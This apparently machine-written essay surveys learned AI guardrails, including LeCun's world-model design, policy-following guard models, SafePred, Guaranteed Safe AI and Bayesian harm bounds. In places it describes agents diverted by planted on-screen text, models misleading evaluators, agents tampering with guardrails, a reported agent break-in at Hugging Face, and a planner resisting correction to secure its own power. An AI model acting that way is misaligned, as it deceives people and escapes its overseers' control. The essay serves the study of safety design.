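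They built a fairer test by combining two rules with two cases. For example:

| | Company kept the data for 400 days | Company kept the data for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data within 90 days | violation | allowed |
| Keep data for at least 90 days | allowed | violation |

In each set of four questions, every rule and every case appears once with each outcome, so a guard has to consider the rule and the case together. Guessing would get all four answers right in 6.25 per cent of sets. LPG, a guard designed to follow whatever policy it receives, got all four right in 1 per cent. A general language model got no sets fully right when it had to answer in one token, but about 74 per cent when it could reason first, in a sample of 40 sets.

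In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the rule each case broke with one that permitted the same conduct. LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1 per cent of cases, although it correctly cited the position of the relevant clause more than 90 per cent of the time. A guard can therefore point to a rule without applying it. They did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, whose step-by-step reasoning might help it apply the rules.

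*LPG* (2026), which introduced the guard, had found the same weakness in other models. The researchers deleted only the rule that each case broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". A small general model switched to "safe" in 64 per cent of cases, and a version that reasoned first did so in 82 per cent. DynaGuard, a larger model built for this work, did so in only 36 per cent. A possible remedy, described in *SingGuard* (2026), is to train a guard on the same content under changed rules, with a new label each time.

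General language models respond more to the policy, but also to its wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four small models recordings of agents at work and a policy to apply. Making the policy more lenient changed between 32 and 71 per cent of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. But moving the exceptions to the front, without changing the policy's meaning, changed up to 9.1 per cent more verdicts than asking again with the same wording. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after rewording than by chance.

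These findings are compatible. A model can respond to a lenient policy by becoming more lenient overall, but to pass the test with two rules and two cases, it must work out how each rule applies to each case.

### Predicted outcomes checked against a policy

SafePred, Chen and colleagues' system for protecting agents that operate a computer, comes closer to LeCun's design because it predicts the outcome of an action before allowing it. One language model converts safety documents into a list of policies. A second acts as the world model, describing in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It also lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed function turns that list into a risk score.

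In one example, an agent had to test a script that needed the user's password. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the word "password" as a guess, which would violate a policy against arbitrary decisions and might leave a credential in the logs. The risk score was 0.8, above the limit of 0.7, so SafePred blocked the action and gave the reason. The agent then stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

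On a set of ordinary computer tasks, SafePred raised policy compliance from 87 to 99 per cent and task success from 22 to 35 per cent. On web tasks in which someone tried to divert the agent, it raised compliance from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent. A guardrail that judged only the present situation reached about 93 per cent compliance on both. In the separate test on recorded steps, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe steps. On the computer tasks, it increased the amount of text processed by 86 per cent and made the agent take about three times as long.

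The improvement in foresight is less certain than it appears from these totals. Chen and colleagues identified 44 computer tasks with delayed risks, and the unguarded agent already complied in 41 of them (93.2 per cent). With SafePred, it complied in three more. The policies also came from the papers that described the test collections, so SafePred was given a written description of the harms it would be tested on. Another language model judged whether the agent had complied.

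Chen and colleagues conclude from SafePred's failures that such guardrails are limited by the quality of their reasoning and of the policy they receive. SafePred failed mainly when the screen contained text planted to divert the agent. It treated that text as a generic warning and did not properly separate real signs of risk from harmless context. Chen and colleagues add that when a policy is ambiguous, the guardrail may misjudge harm even if it correctly predicts what will happen.

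### "Do not mislead the user"

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for the cheapest way to fly to Rome, and it replies, "The cheapest direct flight costs £180." This is true, but a flight with one stop costs £95. Some people would say that the assistant misled the user, who may now think that £180 is the lowest price. Others would say that the word "direct" was enough warning. The rule against misleading users doesn't specify whether a true statement can break it or how carefully the user is expected to read.

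Designers could amend the rule to require the assistant to mention any option that is at least 20 per cent cheaper. This would settle the Rome case, but the assistant would also have to mention a flight with a 30-hour layover. The amendment would not cover a fare that looks cheap until the airline adds a charge for luggage.

In the second case, a ten-year-old asks what an atom looks like, and the assistant says that electrons circle the nucleus like planets round the sun. Physicists abandoned this false picture about a century ago, but the child will probably believe it. Many teachers would still accept it as a first step, though they would be less happy if the assistant gave the same answer to a university student revising for an exam. A rule that allowed "simplifications that suit the user" would handle both cases only if the model could distinguish what suits a child from what suits a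 student.

Both cases have the open texture that Hart described, and the model's training determines how it applies the rule where the wording doesn't settle the answer. Under Constitutional AI, a language model would compare the £180 answer with a fuller one, and its choice would become a training label. If engineers instead used the language model to generate examples for a classifier, it would write the kinds of answer it associates with "misleading". If those were all plain falsehoods, the classifier would have no examples of misleading omissions.

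A model like gpt-oss-safeguard would judge the case directly and write its reasoning, which a person could dispute. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from American law. One gives models instructions for interpreting rules, like the canons courts use, and the other repeatedly rewrites ambiguous rules to make interpretations more consistent. Both showed initial promise. However, models can agree on a wrong interpretation, much as the students who checked programs made many of the same mistakes.

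### What the written rule changes

The main advantage of plain-language rules is that people can read them. A user who thinks the travel assistant should mention cheaper flights can point to the sentence that needs changing and propose another, which nobody can do with the weights of a classifier. Communities could also add their own guardrails, as LeCun suggests, without training a new model for each one.

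Written rules also reduce the number of human labels each new guardrail needs. Anthropic generated most of the examples of harm for its classifiers. Chen and colleagues trained a small version of SafePred on about 1,400 predictions from larger models. It raised compliance on the computer tasks from 87 to 94 per cent, though task success barely improved.

A guardrail written in plain language is still learned, because a trained model applies it. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes Claude's use of human concepts to its training on human text. Much of the human judgement therefore enters before anyone writes the rule, through the text and feedback that taught the model what a word like "mislead" means.

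LeCun also requires guardrails to be immutable, but replacing the model that reads a policy can change the verdicts even if the wording stays the same. In tests by Weng and colleagues, pairs of models applying the same policy agreed on 63 to 88 per cent of cases. Many of these cases were deliberately ambiguous, so agreement would probably be higher in ordinary use. To keep the guardrail fixed, designers would have to freeze the model as well as the text, and the model's errors would then remain for a planner's search to find.

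### Applying written rules to video and robot states

SafePred's predictions are sentences, so it can compare them directly with a written policy. LeCun's world model predicts latent states, so it could use a written rule as a guardrail only if another learned model connected the rule's words to those states.

One could train a model to describe each predicted state in words, but the description would have to include everything relevant to the rule. For example, "The robot hands the man a cup" seems consistent with "do not burn anyone", unless the cup contains boiling water.

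Developers could also turn the predicted state into a picture and check the picture against the written rules. SingGuard already applies written rules to images, and OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check the output of its image generator and of Sora 2, its video generator, step by step. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether image guards change their verdict when the policy changes but the picture doesn't. However, a picture made from a latent state can't reliably show details that the world model left out.

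Speed is also a problem. If a model took one second to judge a plan, judging a million plans would take more than 11 days. At Jev-Guard's 58 milliseconds per plan, it would still take about 16 hours. A reasoning model also gives its verdict in words, which doesn't directly give LeCun's planner a gradient to follow. The planner could use such a model to check a few finished plans, but not to guide the whole search.

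The most practical approach may be to apply the written rule before the robot starts work. A model that can read the rule and interpret video would label recordings as safe or unsafe. Engineers would then train a fast classifier on the latent states of those recordings, using the labels much as Nakamura and colleagues used hand-made labels for spilled sweets. The engineers would have to retrain the classifier whenever the rule changed.

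People could check the labels for "do not spill anything" by looking at the table. For "do not mislead anyone", the recording might show only a robot talking and a person nodding, so the labelling model would have to infer what the person came to believe.

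## In what sense is this a regress, and where could it stop?

A regress is a chain in which each answer raises the same question again. The case against learned guardrails has this form, and it rests on four premises:

1. Some harms, such as deception, are too vague for anyone to write a formula that recognises them in a predicted state. A guardrail against them needs a learned detector.
2. Engineers can't train a detector without a target, such as labels, comparisons or demonstrations.
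3. The target is itself an objective, and it may differ from what the designers want.
4. To find out whether it differs, someone needs another judgement of harm, which may also be wrong.

The conclusion is that however many checks the designers add, the last one rests on a judgement of harm that nobody has checked.

The third premise has the best support, since hurried evaluators and users' thumbs-up ratings have both rewarded answers the designers did not want. The first premise is well supported for deception in open conversation, but less so for narrow tasks, where designers can sometimes write a usable definition of harm.

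A reader of Byrnes's post questioned the second premise. He suggested training a network to predict text and the next frame of video, then asking it how good or bad a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes replied that a network trained only to predict video can't answer that question. Another reader pointed out that engineers could train a simple classifier on what the network had learned, using a modest number of videos labelled with people's feelings. The classifier would still need some labels, but training the network on prediction first may greatly reduce the number.

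The fourth premise is the most contested. A check can sometimes use facts instead of another opinion about harm, as when an X-ray shows a broken wrist. It also doesn't have to be perfect, because several imperfect checks can catch most mistakes if they don't tend to miss the same ones.

The premises therefore show that a guardrail isn't safe just because it is separate from the task or frozen after training, but they don't rule out making a learned guardrail safe enough to use.

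### Three questions in one

The word "regress" covers three questions. Who specifies what counts as harm? What connects that specification to the world? Who checks the result?

Suppose a hospital robot gives patients painkillers, which can slow their breathing dangerously. The doctors specify that fewer than eight breaths a minute counts as harm. To apply this rule, a camera and a trained network count each patient's breaths, and a nurse checks a sample of the records every week.

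Any of these can fail while the others work. The doctors may have forgotten that the drug can also cause confusion. The network may be counting the blanket's movements, and the nurse may see only the network's counts, which look normal. A better camera would not fix the doctors' omission, so a proposal can answer one of the questions and leave the other two open.

### Human judgement as the last word

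People have to decide whether a boxer's broken nose counts as harm, because no instrument could measure it. On this view, the chain ends once those with the authority to decide have done so, as a trial ends with a verdict. This is a good answer to the question of who specifies harm, and other proposals depend on it too. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) want mathematical guarantees for AI systems, but they think collective deliberation should ideally determine how much risk is acceptable.

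A verdict doesn't change the facts, though. A jury can decide that hiding faulty brakes is fraud, but the brakes will still fail if the jury believes a seller's lie about them. Designers also have to choose whose judgement is final and how much those people must know. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm could refer to how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. This would avoid treating a hurried rater's opinion as final, but nobody can observe a hypothetical judgement, so a model would have to predict it.

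A planner may also be able to influence its judges. In Byrnes's example, people on morphine and heroin drips praise the machine, and if their praise were the final judgment, the machine would have succeeded. Designers could ask people outside the situation before the machine acts, but those people would have to rely on the machine's prediction of what will happen.

### Quantities that instruments can measure

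Engineers can check a force sensor against a known weight without asking anyone about harm. Measurement is therefore enough to connect a force limit to the world, and the regress stops there, although people still choose the limit.

The difficulty returns when a measurement stands in for something broader. Suppose a care home penalises its robot for every fall that sensors in the floor record. Even if the sensors were accurate, the robot could eliminate falls by persuading residents to stay in bed, where they would lose the strength to walk. The home could also measure muscle strength, and later loneliness, but someone would first have to notice that each was missing.

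### Proof against a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a world model with a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then checks whether the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Unlike a test, a proof covers every case that the world model describes.

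One of their near-term examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, but the verifier can allow for the model's errors. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with a probability of at least

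(1 − ε)ⁿ

For example, if ε is one in 10,000 and the plan has 1,000 steps, the probability is at least 90 per cent.

Vague harms are hard to specify formally. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 4, people write a logical formula, but neural networks supply the meaning of some of its terms. For example, a rule might require the probability of misleading a listener to stay below 1 per cent, with a network to detect when someone is misled. A verifier might prove that every plan satisfies this rule. But the proof would still be valid if the network gave a convincing lie zero probability of misleading the listener, because a plan to tell that lie would then satisfy the rule.

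Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that learned specifications have serious weaknesses. With most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount would leave several reward functions that fit equally well. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a specification, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. That is a fair defence of their proposal, but it also supports the critics' claim that LeCun's design has not avoided the difficulty. People still have to decide whether the specification is right, even when a proof shows that a plan follows it.

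### An objective that the machine treats as evidence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on systems that remain uncertain about their objective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, apply a similar idea to a reward that a designer has already written down. The machine treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. It assumes that

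P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

where V is how much the designer would really value the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards.

*Inverse Reward Design* gives an example in which Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test map contains no lava, so she forgets to mention it. A true reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would score the robot's behavior the same on that map, so the robot can't tell which one she intends.

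Suppose a square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, all equally likely, and crossing it saves 3 points. Crossing gains the robot 3 points on average but loses it 7 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. In simple simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such a robot reliably avoided lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it was harder to infer from those categories alone which rewards Alice might have meant.

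This weakens the third premise, since a wrong target does less damage when the machine is designed to allow for the possibility that the target may be wrong. However, the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. It needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and a realistic model of how designers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model that leaves out systematic bias, such as that of raters who never notice convincing lies. A machine that didn't allow for this bias might infer that people don't mind such lies.

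LeCun could adopt part of this approach by giving his machine several versions of a guardrail and using whichever predicts the highest cost. Freezing them all would keep the guardrail immutable, but the machine couldn't revise it after asking people what they meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

### A cautious estimate of the probability of harm

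In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider guardrails that block an action if it is too likely to cause harm. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If the correct member is in the minority, the average prediction of harm may be too low. The highest prediction from any member would be a safe upper limit, but it might come from a very implausible theory.

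Their compromise is to multiply each theory's probability, given the data, by the probability of harm it predicts. The guardrail then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. For example:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.050 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The average prediction is about 10 per cent, but the guardrail uses theory B's 20 per cent, so a limit of 15 per cent would block the action. If theory C is true, even 20 per cent is far too low. More data should then make C more probable. If C's probability rises to 6 per cent and those of A and B fall in proportion, C has the largest product of probability and prediction (0.054, against 0.049 for B), and the guardrail's estimate rises to 90 per cent.

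Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the system gave the true theory some probability from the start, and doesn't show how many observations are enough.

The theories can also include different interpretations of a vague rule. If it is unclear whether leaving out a cheaper fare misleads a traveller, the guardrail can use the stricter interpretation as long as it remains plausible. Nobody has to write a formula for harm, but the system needs data that contain information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce those data to future work. They also warn that an agent might tamper with the guardrail by reaching unusual states in which harm goes unrecorded.

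Later work describes a related design called Scientist AI, which separates prediction from the pursuit of goals. The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) depends on the predictor honestly approximating the probabilities that the evidence supports. *AI Safety* (2026) says that software around the predictor would compare the predictor's estimates of harm with preset thresholds. It also recommends independent verification and operational controls, so the predictor would not be the final check.

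### Checking with the help of AI

Another approach is to accept a longer chain in the hope that each link will be easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise a proposed specification or find cases where two versions of it disagree. A person would then only have to judge those cases, which is much easier than thinking of them.

Suppose a reviewer finds a fault in a long log 20 per cent of the time without help and 90 per cent of the time when an assistant points to the right line. If the assistant points to the right line for 80 per cent of faults, the reviewer finds 76 per cent of them. But the assistant is also a learned model, and it may miss the same faults as the guardrail. If it points to only 10 per cent of the faults that the guardrail missed, the reviewer finds 27 per cent of those. An assistant might also argue persuasively for a wrong answer,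 as the models that misled human evaluators did.

Mathematics suits this approach better. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check every step of a formal proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. No comparable program can check whether an answer misled anyone.

### LeCun's turbojets

LeCun doesn't think the regress needs a stopping point. In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that a guardrail will sometimes be wrong, the system will do something unexpected and engineers will correct it. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that people will die if a guardrail is slightly wrong. He compares the process to the development of the turbojet, which can now carry people halfway round the world on a two-engine airliner. Engineers refined the design over decades without discovering a general principle that made jet engines safe, and the changes that made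 the engines better also made them safer.

This defence depends partly on how he expects AI to develop. He predicts gradual progress, with early systems perhaps as intelligent as a cat, so engineers would learn to build guardrails while the machines were still limited. Many groups would build such systems, and well-behaved ones could act against any that went rogue. He also argues that a machine would not want to dominate people unless someone built in that desire. He says orangutans are almost as smart as humans but have no desire to dominate, because they are not a social species.

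LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that removes deceptive messages as a spam filter removes junk mail. But the assistant would have to recognise deception, so it would need the kind of learned detector that the regress is about.

If LeCun is right about the rest, the regress is only a minor problem. A guardrail wouldn't have to be right before anyone used it, as long as engineers could correct its mistakes before any caused serious harm.

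He takes a similar view of this year's incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Interviewed for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls the incidents "totally preventable". He blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained the agents, and says many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher has made a similar criticism.

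The incidents don't test LeCun's design, because these agents weren't built to it, but they do support his view that people can survive a failure and learn from it. However, LeCun also says the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to. A system that follows its instructions and still breaks into a company has a misspecified objective. A better sandbox would limit the damage but wouldn't correct that objective.

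Trial and error works only when people can see a failure and survive it. Suppose 1,000 robots each work ten hours a day, and a guardrail fails once in every 100,000 hours of work. If each failure breaks a plate, engineers will learn of one about every ten days and can soon improve the guardrail, but if the failures are convincing lies, they may learn of none. Reports of lying could even fall because the robots had become better at it.

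Engineering history gives some support to both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Theory did more for bridges than LeCun says it did for turbojets, but engineers could also see which bridges had fallen. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI tested for months before release. Users found ways round its safety measures within a day, so public use exposed a weakness the tests had missed, quickly and without catastrophe.

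Byrnes doubts that trial and error would be fast enough for LeCun's machine. Even if engineers could reproduce a failure on their own computers, they might not know how to fix it, because nobody has a reliable way to make a neural network handle inputs found by searching for ones that fool it. He also worries that if developers learn to build powerful planners first, and perhaps publish the method, others could use it before anyone knows how to make such machines care about people.

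A capable planner might also have a reason to resist correction. LeCun proposes drives resembling hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that a machine with a drive to keep its battery charged could foresee that people might stop charging it, and look for a way to charge itself without permission. It would seek control as a means to an end, without needing an inborn desire to dominate. This argument concerns machines much more capable than today's, and LeCun would presumably expect to see weaker forms of the problem first. Those early failures would help only if people could recognise them.

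### Kindness in the brain

The human brain is another reason to think the regress can stop. People's social drives are partly innate, and most people find some pleasure in others' joy and some discomfort in their pain. Evolution produced these drives without anyone labelling examples of harm. If the brain works roughly as LeCun's architecture does, there must be some fixed cost function that leads to kindness, at least when the brain develops in the right surroundings.

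Byrnes accepts that this is probably possible and often makes the argument himself, but he objects that nobody knows what code to write. Genes can't contain a list of the people a child will come to love, so the brain must somehow connect an innate drive to things it learns later. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how a machine would do this.

Byrnes also says the argument is not conclusive. Kindness may depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which would be impractical for a machine. People also have selfish drives, which sometimes override their social ones. The brain therefore shows that a fixed cost function can produce kindness, but not that it can produce a guardrail that always holds.

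Roman Leventov, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, proposed adding an "altruism controller" to the architecture. It would record how much of each plan comes from social costs and how much from costs such as power use. Saving power might normally dominate a plan for moving an arm, while people's happiness should dominate a plan for the whole day. If the share from social costs in a day's plan suddenly fell from its usual 70 per cent to 10 per cent, the controller would make the machine reconsider. Leventov acknowledged that the controller could fail, or that the machine could tamper with it.

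The controller would also depend on the social costs being right. A plan to keep people on heroin drips could score very well on joy and praise, so the controller would have no basis for rejecting it.

Leventov also suggested training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan respects human standards in ethics, psychology, science and other fields. He thought the biggest obstacle might be that people disagree about those standards. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinions mattered, and that person were sure what good reasoning in all these fields looked like, he still wouldn't know, even vaguely, what code would capture their view.

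They also discussed how an immutable cost could work when the meaning of the latent states it reads changes as the machine learns. Leventov proposed treating immutability as a matter of degree. People would revise the intrinsic cost very slowly and cautiously, and the higher levels of the world model would also change slowly enough for people and the other modules to keep up. He suggested that these levels might change little over five years. This would make the machine easier to supervise, but it would also rule out much of the continual learning that LeCun wants. It doesn't end the regress either, because someone still has to judge whether each revision is an improvement.

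### What a separate guardrail gains

Even if a guardrail is learned, it helps to keep it separate from the rest of the machine, because engineers can then test it without letting the machine act. If it recognises all of 3,000 harmful scenes chosen at random from some collection, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about one in 1,000 of the harmful scenes in that collection. They can also repeat the test whenever they retrain the world model. The test doesn't cover the unusual plans that a search may find, but engineers still learn more from it than they could from a system with no separate guardrail.

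Despite his criticism, Byrnes sees a similar advantage in the architecture. Even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside the world model and the critic, engineers know where each one is, what it does and how it learns, which gives them more ways to intervene.

A separate guardrail can also reject a plan before the robot acts on it. Designers can change the task without retraining the guardrail, and they can have a different team build the guardrail, so that the people who want the robot to work faster don't also decide what counts as dangerous.

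Finally, engineers can put hard limits beneath a learned guardrail. In the care home, the guardrail might wrongly allow the robot to pull a frightened resident back into bed. A limit on force would still prevent the robot from pulling hard enough to injure her, but it would not stop the robot from persuading her to stay in bed.
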